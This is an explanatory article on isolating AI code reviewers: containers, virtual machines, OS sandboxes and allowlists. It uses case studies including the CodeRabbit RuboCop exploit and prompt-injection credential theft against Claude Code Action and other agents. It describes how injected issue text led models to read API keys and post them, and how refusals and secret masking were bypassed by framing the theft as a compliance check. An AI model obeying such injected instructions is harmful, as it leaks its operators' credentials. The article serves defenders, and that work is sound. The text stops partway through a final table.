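# Running AI code reviewers on untrusted repositories: containers, virtual machines and allowlists

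## What an AI code reviewer runs, and what counts as a security boundary

An AI code reviewer is a language model, together with the program and tools around it, that examines changes to software and reports on them. It works on a diff, the line-by-line changes that someone proposes to a code repository. On hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab, a diff usually arrives in a pull request (a "merge request" on GitLab), which asks a project's maintainers to merge it. Anyone may open a pull request on a public project. GitHub offers a reviewer as part of its Copilot product, CodeRabbit sells one that connects to both sites, and some firms build their own.

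A reviewer that only read text could do little harm beyond producing a bad review, but many current reviewers also fetch the whole repository, install its dependencies, run analysis programs over it and let the model issue commands. If an attacker controls the repository, or just the files in one pull request, each of these steps could let them run code of their choice on the host, the machine running the reviewer. This is called remote code execution. The host may hold keys to private repositories, cloud accounts or the review company's own systems. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated remote code execution against several widely used AI coding tools.

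### One review, step by step

Vendors arrange the work differently, but a typical review goes through these steps.

1. The trigger. Opening the pull request starts a job. In the reviewer that the cloud company Upsun built for itself, which Upsun's *Building an AI code review agent for GitLab* describes, the job runs on a CI runner, the machine that carries out a project's automatic tests and often has access to its secrets. Copilot's reviewer works in a similar way: according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026), it runs on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. None of the stranger's code has run yet.

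2. Checkout. The version-control program Git copies the repository to the machine and works out the diff and its history. Copying files does not execute them. Git can start other programs, though. A repository's hidden `.git` folder may hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, and a configuration file that can name programs to run. An ordinary clone does not bring either from the server. They matter when an attacker supplies a ready-made folder, or when code from another step writes to them, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists both among the files that its sandboxing software protects by default. Code can run here, under those conditions.

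3. Dependencies. To analyse a project properly the reviewer may need the libraries it uses. Google Cloud, describing how CodeRabbit works, gives `npm install` as an example of this stage. Package managers can run installation scripts, and the pull request may change both the scripts and the list of packages. Code can run here, before the model has received a single line.

4. Linters and other static analysers. These programs look for mistakes without running the project, and CodeRabbit uses more than 50 of them. Many linters take their settings from a file in the repository. That file can name a plug-in to load, and for some linters it is itself a program. Code can run here too, although the tool's purpose is only to read.

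5. Builds and tests. A reviewer that runs the project's test suite runs the stranger's code on purpose, and the attacker needs no trick at all.

6. The model call. The application assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. Upsun's reviewer includes the description of the merge request and earlier comments. CodeRabbit's also takes in linked tickets and the rule files that projects keep for coding agents, as its makers explain in Data Phoenix's *Inside CodeRabbit*. Text goes out and text comes back, so no code runs, but the attacker's words are now in front of the model.

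7. Tool calls. The model can reply with a request to search the code, open a file or run a shell command. The application carries out the request, returns the result, and the exchange repeats. Copilot's reviewer can also call on outside systems through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, as GitHub's *Shape Copilot code review around your team* (2026) explains. If the tools include a shell, code can run here, and the stranger's text may have influenced which code.

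8. The comment. Upsun's reviewer produces a summary and inline comments, some with a suggested change that the author can apply with one click. Posting runs nothing, but it requires a credential, and a comment on a public project can carry out secrets that an earlier step read.

Calling a model exposes the reviewer to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README file with unusual instructions, which its coding agent, Claude Code, might incorporate into its actions. Rule files make the problem harder because they are meant to instruct the model, so an attacker who can edit one doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code study of coding agents, found that the agent Cline reads four kinds of rule file, including files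 written for competing products.

Prompt injection and direct execution call for different defences. An installation script or linter plug-in runs regardless of the model's output, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would leave the dependency, linter and test steps open to attack.

### Security boundaries

What that code can do depends on what separates it from anything worth stealing. A security boundary is a separation that has to hold even when everything on one side of it is hostile. In its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft describes a boundary as separating the code and data of "security domains with different levels of trust". Microsoft intends to issue a fix for a reported flaw if it violates the goal of a boundary or a security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, the company considers fixing it in the next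 version of Windows.

Microsoft's criteria list ten security boundaries, and by default nothing else counts as one. The list includes the separation between virtual machines but excludes Windows Server Containers, because they share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network. Microsoft advises customers whose tenants may attack each other to use containers with Hyper-V isolation, which fall within the virtual machine boundary. User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks an administrator to approve a system change, belongs to a class of useful protections that Microsoft calls defence in depth. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for ways around these protections. Its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* likewise says that bypassing the consent prompt is not a vulnerability, because the prompt was never a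 boundary.

An approval prompt in a code reviewer is much like that consent prompt. Microsoft's list covers only Windows, not Linux or AI products, but its test is useful for AI code reviewers too. A team choosing a reviewer can ask the vendor whether it would fix a bypass of a given limit as a vulnerability or accept it as a known limitation.

Anthropic defines a security boundary as a separation between components with different trust levels, and suggests keeping valuable things on the opposite side from untrusted code. One way to do this is with a credential proxy, a program outside the isolated environment that adds keys to outgoing requests. The code inside can then use a service without holding the key.

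### Four places for a limit

A designer can rely on the model's own judgement, on rules in the application, on an operating-system sandbox around some of the application's processes, or on a container or virtual machine around the whole application. Most products combine several of these.

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and some products add another model as a guard. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has a component, Guardian, that scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80, as Rombaut found in its source code. Claude Code has a classifier that reviews actions in its auto mode, which Anthropic describes as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Such guards will stop some attacks, but their judgments are probabilistic, and an attacker can reword an injection and try again. On a public project, the attacker can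 do this by opening another pull request. A guard also reviews only the actions that pass through it, and an installation script can take actions that don't.

Rules in the application, such as permission settings, command filters and approval prompts, are more predictable. Together they make up an application-level sandbox, in which the reviewing program enforces limits on itself. A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code evaluates its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs. Cline has a filter that blocks dangerous shell operators. Approval prompts let a person decide what runs, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they approve.

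A command filter only compares the text of a command with a pattern, so when a command starts a test suite, the filter cannot check what the tests do. Claude Code's settings, for example, let users list commands that should run outside its sandbox. Anthropic notes that a pattern for Docker does not match a script that calls Docker internally, or a command that gives Docker's full path. A miss there is harmless because the command stays in the sandbox, but a rule meant to forbid Docker would let Docker run if it had the same gap.

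Better patterns would not fix the underlying weakness, which is that the checker runs in the same environment as the code it checks. A hostile plug-in that loads into the reviewer's process shares its memory, and may be able to alter the checker or directly call the functions it guards. A hostile script that the reviewer starts as a separate process has its own memory but, unless something else restricts it, runs under the same user account. It can then open the same files and use the same stored credentials without further checks. An attacker can bypass the checker by finding a single route to a file or network connection that it doesn't cover.

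Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a module called `vm` that gives a piece of code its own set of global variables. Despite its name, the module doesn't create a virtual machine that simulates a computer. *VM (executing JavaScript)*, the module's documentation, says that it "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

Java's first release included a Security Manager, which let the Java runtime refuse file or network access to untrusted code, chiefly applets, the small programs that browsers once downloaded from web pages. Any library method that touched a protected resource had to consult it first. This was feasible in Java 1.0, which had only eight core packages. By 2024, according to *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), more than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to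 do ordinary work. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) also describes permissions that allowed a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, in large part because few people used it and it took a lot of work to maintain. The decision therefore does not prove that in-process checks must always fail. But in the advice that came with the change, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) and operating-system mechanisms for sandboxing Java, and write that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways to bypass" the interception of calls inside the runtime.

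### Sandboxes around some processes, or around all of them

In an OS-level sandbox, the kernel enforces the restrictions. Linux has Bubblewrap and Landlock, and macOS has Seatbelt. When a confined process tries to open a file outside its permitted area, the kernel blocks the attempt, however the command was worded. Child processes inherit the restrictions, so a malicious test suite is confined in the same way as the shell that started it. Such a sandbox can be a full security boundary, and Microsoft's list of ten security boundaries includes one, AppContainer.

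The kernel, however, enforces a sandbox's restrictions only on the processes that the application places in the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run in the main process under permission rules, while local MCP servers and command hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set events) run with the user's full access. A sandbox entry that denies access to a key file therefore stops a shell command from opening the file but does not stop the built-in Read tool. Likewise, a list of permitted domains limits downloads from the shell but does not limit the web-fetching tool.

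Settings can open further gaps. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on and it cannot start, for example because a package is missing, commands run without it unless another setting makes the program exit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. Depending on the mode, a person approves the retry, a classifier does, or nobody does. Administrators can disable these retries. Codex CLI has a related tool that lets the model request wider sandbox access mid-session.

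The lists of what a sandbox permits or forbids matter as much as the sandboxing mechanism. An allowlist permits only what it names, whereas a denylist permits everything except what it names. In the product described in Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, sandboxed commands could write only to the working directory and its subdirectories, which is an allowlist, but could read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, which is a denylist. If someone forgets an allowlist entry, a build breaks and somebody notices, but a forgotten denylist entry can leave a password file readable, probably without anyone noticing until it has been stolen.

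If the whole application runs inside a container or virtual machine, the sandbox covers all of its tools. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic also offers a hybrid, a "sandbox runtime" that wraps the entire Claude Code process in the Seatbelt or Bubblewrap restrictions that the built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands. Users can therefore choose how strong the isolation is separately from how much of the application it covers.

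Isolating the whole application protects the host but leaves whatever is inside exposed. If the reviewer's keys are in the container, they are exposed to any hostile code running there. CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* says the company creates a sandbox for each review that holds one short-lived token for the repository and no other secrets. Egress, or outbound network traffic, needs its own limit. The shayon.dev blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) notes that even a virtual machine does not help if hostile code can send every secret it reads to an outside server.

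### Isolation in thirteen coding agents

Coding agents, which write and fix software, use the same loop of model calls and tool calls as reviewers, and several have public source code. Rombaut compared 13 of them at fixed versions from early 2026. The groups below follow the study's classification. The right-hand column, which is not from the study, explains what each arrangement means for hostile code.

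| Isolation | Agents | What it means for hostile code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, commands run in the local shell | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode | Only approval rules or a watching user stand in the way |
| A fresh subshell for each command | mini-swe-agent | Same files and network as the user |
| Snapshots of the project after each tool call | Cline | The user can undo changes to the project, but access is unrestricted |
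| OS-level sandbox | Codex CLI | The kernel restricts files and network |
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | Commands have no direct access to the host's files |
| Edits held in memory | Moatless Tools | The agent's edits stay off the disk; the design serves its search method |
| Not applicable | Agentless | The model cannot run commands; Docker is for tests only |

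The study's abstract lists execution isolation among the features on which agents converge. Its detailed findings support that only for agents that solve benchmark problems unattended, most of which use Docker. The five interactive tools have no common practice, and only Codex CLI has limits that the kernel enforces. Rombaut reaches the same conclusion about interactive agents.

According to shayon.dev, Gemini CLI supports a sandbox but ships with it off, so "none" in the table describes only the default. In the Docker group, OpenHands keeps its controller on the host and sends commands over HTTP to a small server inside a container, so part of the application runs outside the container. Claude Code is missing from the table because Rombaut studied only agents with published source code.

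Agentless shows how much the need for isolation depends on what the model is allowed to do. Its model never runs commands and only produces text, which ordinary code then parses. A reviewer built this way would send a diff to a model and post the reply. It would skip the dependency, linter, test and tool-call steps, but would lose most of the context that vendors added those steps to provide.

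## CodeRabbit, 2025: a linter left outside the sandbox

In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security told CodeRabbit that they had used a single pull request to run their own code on one of its production servers. The code sent them the server's secrets, including a key that gave read and write access to customers' GitHub repositories, some of them private. The researchers got in through RuboCop, the linter that CodeRabbit runs on Ruby code, and did not need prompt injection.

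*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes an attack that did not depend on a mistake by any customer. The researchers signed up for a free trial, installed the service on a new private repository and opened a pull request containing a RuboCop configuration file and a Ruby file that the configuration listed as an extension. CodeRabbit searched the repository for RuboCop settings and passed them to the linter, which loaded and so executed the extension. The researchers' code then sent the server's environment variables to a machine they controlled.

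### Why a linter executes code

RuboCop's checks are small Ruby programs, and a team can add its own by writing one and telling RuboCop where to find it. RuboCop's *Plugins* documents two settings for this, an older one that loads any Ruby file and a newer one for packaged plug-ins. The maintainers do not plan to remove the older setting, because people use it for in-house checks.

The configuration file can also run code without naming an extension. According to RuboCop's *Configuration*, the linter first processes the file as a template and evaluates any code in it. A service that only deleted the extension setting would still have run that code. The file can also inherit settings from a web address, so part of the configuration may never appear in the diff.

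None of this is a flaw in RuboCop when it is used as its developers intended, because someone who lints their own project already trusts the project's code enough to run it. CodeRabbit ran RuboCop on configuration written by strangers.

Many other tools behave this way. BoostSecurity's *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)* draws on a catalogue of common build and test tools that an attacker can exploit by controlling the files around them. The table gives some of its examples.

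| Tool | Ordinary purpose | What a hostile repository can make it do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stylelint, golangci-lint | Lint stylesheets and Go code | Load a plug-in and run it |
| Vale | Check the style of prose | Leak secrets, though not run arbitrary code |
| make, rake | Carry out build tasks | Run shell commands written in the project's files |
| go generate | Produce Go source code | Run commands embedded in any Go file |
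| MSBuild, Docker | Build software | Execute code or read files during the build |
| cargo test | Run a Rust project's tests | Run whatever the tests contain |
| Yarn | Install JavaScript packages | Start a different program in its own place |
| npm, Bundler | Install JavaScript and Ruby packages | Fetch malicious packages |

In November 2026, CodeRabbit listed 59 supported analysis tools, including stylelint, golangci-lint and Vale. Almost all were on by default. Any of them may gain a new way to load code in its next release. Amiet concludes that trying to stop code execution tool by tool "sounds like an impossible task" and that a review service should assume untrusted code will run.

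To reduce the risk, BoostSecurity suggests that a review service point each tool at a configuration file in a directory the attacker cannot write to. It also suggests that toolmakers follow Trivy, a security scanner that runs external modules as WebAssembly, a format designed to confine code in web browsers. A review service has to apply the first measure correctly to every tool, and it depends on the toolmakers for the second.

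### From environment variables to customers' repositories

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Unless the program removes them, it passes them on to any other program it launches. Many services keep their keys in these variables, and RuboCop had inherited CodeRabbit's keys.

The list included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a GitLab access token, an encryption password, and the address, username and password of a PostgreSQL database. An attacker running code on the server could probably have connected to that database over the internal network. The most damaging item was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App.

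A GitHub App is the identity under which an outside service acts on GitHub. An account owner who installs the app chooses which repositories it may use and grants it permissions. The service proves that it is the app with a private key, which is the same for all customers. As GitHub explains, the service signs a short-lived request with this key and names one installation, and GitHub returns an access token for that installation. Unless the service asks for less, the token covers every repository the customer selected and every permission the customer granted.

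These tokens expire after an hour. (Amiet gives ten minutes, but that is the limit for the signed request.) The expiry offers little protection once the key has leaked, because whoever holds it can get a new token for any installation at any time. According to GitHub, the key never expires and works until the app's owner revokes it.

CodeRabbit's app had more than 80,000 installations when Amiet wrote, and each could cover many repositories. The figure of one million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website and, as Amiet points out, probably includes some on GitLab and other platforms. The GitHub key therefore gave access to a large but somewhat uncertain number of repositories.

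With write access, an attacker could have pushed commits, rewritten a project's history or replaced its downloadable files with malware. The app lacked permission to edit workflow files, which define a project's automated jobs on GitHub, so an attacker could not have changed those jobs directly but could have pushed other code to exploit a badly written one. CodeRabbit also used its product to review its own code, so the key gave access to the company's private repositories too.

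The researchers only listed some directories on the server, read a couple of files, tried the key on a few installations and listed the names of CodeRabbit's private repositories. They did not go through all the installations because thousands of requests in the app's name might have disrupted the service.

GitHub calls the private key "the single most valuable secret" for an app and recommends a key vault that signs requests without revealing the key. It considers an environment variable a weaker alternative. A vault might not have stopped the attack, because hostile code on a server with signing rights can also request signatures. But the attacker would have lost that ability after losing access to the server, instead of keeping a copy of the key.

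CodeRabbit had a sandbox at the time and may also have had a virtual machine. Giannini and Gill (2025), in *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs*, say the service ran in microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, on Google's Cloud Run. Each instance handled up to eight reviews at once, and a program called Jailkit confined individual processes inside it. Their article appeared in April 2025, after the fix but before the public disclosure, and gives RuboCop as an example of a tool that needs sandboxing. If the same arrangement existed in January, the virtual machine protected Google's other customers but not CodeRabbit's secrets, which were inside it with the linter. In that case, only Jailkit separated a stranger's code from those secrets, and RuboCop was running outside Jailkit.

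Meanwhile, CodeRabbit reviewed the malicious pull request as usual and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct but had no effect on the linter, which ran as a separate step without waiting for the model's review.

### CodeRabbit's response and present design

Kudelski reported the flaw on January 24, 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company confirmed the problem and disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and moved RuboCop into its existing sandbox within twelve. An audit found no other tool running outside the sandbox. CodeRabbit then added automatic checks that block deployment of any service that would run outside it. Both companies published their accounts in August.

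The company reported "no evidence of any other unauthorized access" and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. It did not disclose which records it had examined or how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough its search was.

CodeRabbit now destroys each review's sandbox, and the single repository token inside it, when the review ends, according to the company's *What the Vercel breach taught us*. The sandbox cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal services, but tools can connect to the internet when they need to. In the conference slides *LLMs Behind Bars*, CodeRabbit engineer Pai adds that the program directing the model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The company starts about 500,000 sandboxes a day, each in around 0.7 seconds, so speed is hardly a reason to run a tool outside the sandbox.

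The company also restricts the linters themselves. CodeRabbit's *RuboCop* page states that the service generates or wraps the configuration file and allows only 15 named extensions. If the repository specifies any other extension, CodeRabbit skips RuboCop. For the JavaScript linter ESLint, CodeRabbit checks plug-ins against an allowlist but uses the repository's configuration unchanged. That configuration may be a JavaScript program, so CodeRabbit still relies mainly on the sandbox to contain ESLint.

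### Qodo Merge and the limits of a denylist

CodeRabbit had a sandbox but failed to run one tool inside it. Qodo Merge, a competing reviewer, tried instead to block dangerous settings by name. Amiet found flaws in Qodo Merge in 2024 and presented them that December at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, where a listener suggested looking at CodeRabbit next.

One of the 2024 flaws let a pull request commenter change the reviewer's settings so that it sent its GitHub token to an outside server. Qodo responded with a denylist of 16 forbidden settings. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes bypassing the denylist through Qodo Merge's configuration library, which evaluated certain values as expressions. Qodo then forbade one more setting, and Amiet bypassed that too.

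The same library read a configuration file from the repository. In the hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, the researchers used such a file to copy the server's environment variables into a setting, then asked the reviewer to display its settings in a comment. The variables included a key with administrator rights over one of Qodo's Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Qodo acknowledged the report in April 2025 and closed that route the next day by disabling all expression evaluation.

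But the library also let a configuration file include a Python file and run it. In September 2025 Amiet reported using this feature to execute code on the production server. The leaked variables contained the same AWS key, which was still valid. This time Qodo replaced the key and disallowed such inclusions. Qodo said the key belonged to a development environment without customer data. Some of the secrets that Amiet could list with the key had "prod" in their names, but Qodo said they were misnamed. Even if Qodo was right, code running on the production server could have reached customers' repositories without the AWS key. Qodo Merge Pro had more than 15,000 installations, each with write access to at least one repository.

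Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms a remote code execution flaw and says the researcher reached sensitive credentials. Qodo had found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. The response is undated and does not name the researcher.

### The same attack against a sealed container

If CodeRabbit had run RuboCop in a container with a copy of the repository, no secrets and no outbound network access, RuboCop would still have loaded the extension and run the researchers' code. But there would have been no keys in that code's environment, and it could not have reached the database or an outside server. The container would not have needed a GitHub token either, because a process outside it would have fetched the repository. Without the app's private key, the researchers' code could not have given them access to customers' repositories.

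The attacker would still control the linter's output, so the program outside the container has to treat it as text the attacker wrote. CodeRabbit bases its review comments partly on its tools' findings, so hostile code could hide real problems, invent false ones or include text meant to influence the model. The code could also send data out of the container if the reviewer repeats the output in a public comment, though in this case the only data to steal would be a repository that the attacker could already read. Comments can also do harm by containing commands. Another of the 2024 flaws in Qodo Merge, as Amiet recalls, involved prompting the model to write a GitLab command, such as one that approves a merge request. Qodo Merge posted the command, and GitLab carried it out with the reviewer's permissions.

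Hostile code could also waste processor time and memory, or tamper with a cache that later reviews use. Time limits and disposable containers deal with most of that. A flaw in the shared kernel would be more serious, since it could let the attacker reach the host and any keys stored there. Pai ranks microVMs above containers for this reason, and a later section compares the two.

A container without network access would also break some legitimate reviews. RuboCop could not fetch shared settings from a web address, and ESLint could not install the packages that a project's configuration requires. CodeRabbit's current sandbox supports these functions by letting its tools reach the internet, but this adds risk because the sandbox also holds a token. An attacker could send that token out and use it until it expired.

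How much damage that would do depends on the token's permissions. On a public project, a stranger can open the pull request, but the token gives access to the project's own repository. GitHub lets a service request a read-only token, which would give the stranger nothing new on a public project. A token that could also write would let them change the project's code without waiting for anyone to merge the pull request. CodeRabbit's description of its sandbox does not specify whether the token can write.

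## Claude Code's GitHub Action, 2026: one tool inside the sandbox, another outside it

CodeRabbit runs reviews on its own servers, but a project can run a reviewer itself on GitHub Actions. A maintainer adds a workflow file, which lists jobs and the events that start them. GitHub runs each job on a CI runner, usually a virtual machine that it discards afterwards. The secrets on that machine may include the API key the reviewer needs to call its model. Anthropic's Claude Code Action works this way. Projects use it to review pull requests, sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests, which anyone can post on a public project) and write code.

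### What a pull request from a fork receives

People without write access to a project propose changes by opening a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Two triggers with similar names can start a job when the pull request arrives, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that they give the job very different powers.

| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
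| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the workflow file comes from | The pull request, merged with the project | The project's default branch |
| What the standard checkout step fetches | The same merged code | The default branch |
| GitHub token | Read-only | Can read and write |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |
| Maintainer approval | GitHub applies the project's approval policy | Not among the protections GitHub lists |

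A stranger can rewrite the workflow itself under `pull_request`, so GitHub gives the job very little worth stealing. It gives `pull_request_target` jobs access to secrets because the workflow and the code are the maintainers' own. But a job can expose those secrets if one step fetches the stranger's code and a later step runs it. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request" and blames it for several attacks in which a compromised project endangered its users. The step that runs the code doesn't have to be an obvious build or test, as the CodeRabbit case showed. The same mistake is possible with other triggers that come with secrets, such as the one for new comments on an issue.

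GitHub has made `pull_request_target` harder to misuse. Since December 2025, GitHub has taken the workflow file for this trigger only from the default branch, so an attacker can no longer target an old branch with a flawed workflow (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that blocks fetching a fork's code in the most common of these patterns, and scheduled the same block for older versions in July. A maintainer can turn the block off, and it does not cover code that a workflow downloads by other means.

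GitHub scheduled a stronger default for December 2, 2026, a month later than it first planned. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories are exempt. These policies are part of a system that GitHub (2026) introduced in June, which also lets a project restrict who may start a workflow.

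An AI reviewer fits neither trigger well. Under `pull_request`, a job for a pull request from a fork does not receive the model's API key and cannot post a comment, so a reviewer that needs both will fail. Under `pull_request_target`, the reviewer has both, but the project's secrets are on the same machine as a model reading a stranger's text. GitHub's new rules do little about this problem. Even if a maintainer allows the trigger, fetches the diff only as text and never runs the fork's code, prompt injection could still lead the model to misuse its tools.

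A project can require a maintainer to approve `pull_request` jobs from all outside contributors before they start, which gives the maintainer a chance to look at the pull request first. GitHub says the purpose is to prevent abuse of its computing power. Approval doesn't change which secrets the job receives, and it is a weak check for prompt injection. For instance, GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays a pull request's description, but a model that receives the raw text can still read them.

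### Shell commands inside, file reads outside

In June 2026, Microsoft described how an outsider could extract a project's Anthropic API key through Claude Code Action. Anthropic had anticipated attacks of this kind. The action could run the model's shell commands in an OS-level sandbox built on Bubblewrap and remove secrets from the commands' environment variables. It removed the secrets automatically in workflows that people without write access could trigger.

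Claude Code's Read tool had no such protection, because it runs in the main process, outside the sandbox. That process still had the API key in its environment.

Linux presents information about running processes as files in a directory called `/proc`. One of these files contains the environment variables a process started with. Microsoft's researchers wrote instructions of the kind an outsider could put in an issue or a comment, and the model responded by opening this file with the Read tool, which returned the key. According to Microsoft, the key would not have been in the result if Read had run in the same sandboxed process as the shell commands.

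Bubblewrap itself did not fail. As with RuboCop at CodeRabbit, the application had left one tool outside the boundary.

Two other defences failed in the same test. Claude was likely to refuse to print a recognisable key, and GitHub automatically hides credentials in known formats. The researchers got past both by presenting the task as a compliance check and having the model alter the key before printing it. An attacker would then have needed a way to get the text out, which could be a web request, a comment on the issue or the job's public log, depending on the workflow. On a public project the workflow file is also public, so an attacker could work out the best route beforehand.

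Microsoft demonstrated all this in a workflow of its own, with the protection for shell commands turned on. The researchers first had an AI model probe the running action for an hour and learned nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave a model the action's source code and the obfuscated code of the software beneath it, and directed the analysis themselves.

Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 29, 2026. Anthropic mitigated it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks the Read tool from opening some files in `/proc`, regardless of the user's settings.

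### Whether a list of blocked files is enough

The Read tool refuses to open files on a denylist, which stops the attack Microsoft demonstrated. But the tool still runs in the main process, and the key is still in that process's environment. If the list omits a sensitive file, or if another tool in the same process can reach the key, an attacker can try again.

Anthropic could close more of the gap with an allowlist that confined Read to the repository under review. That rule would have blocked access to the `/proc` file even if nobody at Anthropic had thought of it. A credential proxy would go further by keeping the model key out of the main process. But the allowlist would block reads that users may want, such as a shared library elsewhere on the machine, and the proxy would be another component to maintain. A short denylist disrupts much less, so it is a reasonable first response six days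 after a report.

The action's history gives good reason to expect more gaps. Anthropic removed secrets from shell commands in response to earlier attacks. *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), by RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, describes those attacks.

By default, Claude Code Action accepts requests only from people with write access to the repository. The permission check also accepted any GitHub App, regardless of its permissions, on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed it. But anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public project. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the requester was human.

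An outsider could therefore send text to a model that Anthropic had meant to receive only trusted input. In RyotaK's demonstration, the model read the environment variables with a shell command that needed no approval, then wrote them into the public issue. The variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own source repository, where an attacker could have changed the code and so reached the projects that depend on it.

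RyotaK reported the faulty check on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. A second report concerned an example workflow from Anthropic that many projects had copied. The workflow let any GitHub user start the job, and the action published a summary of the model's work by default. An attacker could make the workflow's token appear in that summary, then use the token to edit a trusted person's issue just before a more powerful workflow read it.

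Fixes and new bypasses alternated from February to April. Anthropic switched off the public summary by default, restricted a command that could send data to outside addresses, made the action ignore text edited after the job began, and removed secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude Code starts. It rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system and advises projects not to open the action to outsiders, even with limited permissions.

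Elad Meged of Novee Security found three more flaws in the action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before, and presented them in August at the Black Hat USA conference. Witts (2026) outlines them in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Claude Code ran 23 checks on shell commands, but they treated one Git option as harmless text when Git would treat it as the name of a program to run. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets with read commands that Claude Code approved automatically, and finally with the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

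The last of these involved Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which also runs in the main process. The tool could fetch pages without approval from sites on an allowlist, which included all of Hugging Face. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, explains that an attacker could publish files there and have Claude request some of them. Hugging Face counted each request as a download, so the pattern of download counts could reveal a secret.

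Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, well after the version that blocked the `/proc` files. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity of 6.0, and MITRE's record lists no known exploitation. The May fix closed one instance of the fault but not this route, which could leak any file, environment variable or command output that Claude could read. Similar flaws remain possible as long as secrets share a process with a model that reads strangers' text, and only application rules restrain that process.

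### A reviewer for trusted pull requests only

Anthropic publishes a second action, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, which looks for security flaws in pull requests. Anthropic warns in the README that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that projects should use it only on trusted pull requests. It recommends requiring approval for all external contributors, so that a maintainer looks at a pull request before the action runs.

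The restriction excludes pull requests from people the project doesn't know, which are the ones it might most want reviewed for security. It is also easy to miss. Anthropic's 2025 launch announcement, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, promotes the action as a way to analyse every new pull request and does not mention trust. Anthropic's help page, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, recommends the action for all repositories that contain production code and also omits the warning.

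The README's sample workflow runs the action under `pull_request` and takes the API key from the project's secrets. GitHub withholds those secrets from forks, so a project that copies the sample gets some protection that the action itself does not provide. A project is in more danger if it switches to `pull_request_target` to stop reviews of outside contributions from failing.

Anthropic added security considerations to the documentation after a report from the researcher Aonan Guan, whose account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The action copied a pull request's title directly into the model's prompt, placed no limits on the model's tools, and passed all its environment variables to the program that ran the model. Using only a hostile title, Guan made Claude run commands, collect the API key and the GitHub token, and report them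 as a "security finding", which the action posted as a comment.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4, and paid Guan $100. It said it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection, and it blocked the command Guan used to list running processes. Guan pointed out that another common command gives the same information, and argues that allowlists are the only defensible way to control tools, secrets and network access.

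### The same weakness in other vendors' agents

Guan named the attack "Comment and Control" because GitHub comments carry both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try it on other companies' agents. Meged did the same independently, testing each vendor's agent in its default configuration on the vendor's own repository, so that no vendor could blame a customer's settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single GitHub issue from an outsider could be enough to start Meged's attacks.

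| Product | Researcher | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Guan and colleagues | Text in an issue and its comments led the agent to post its API key publicly | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
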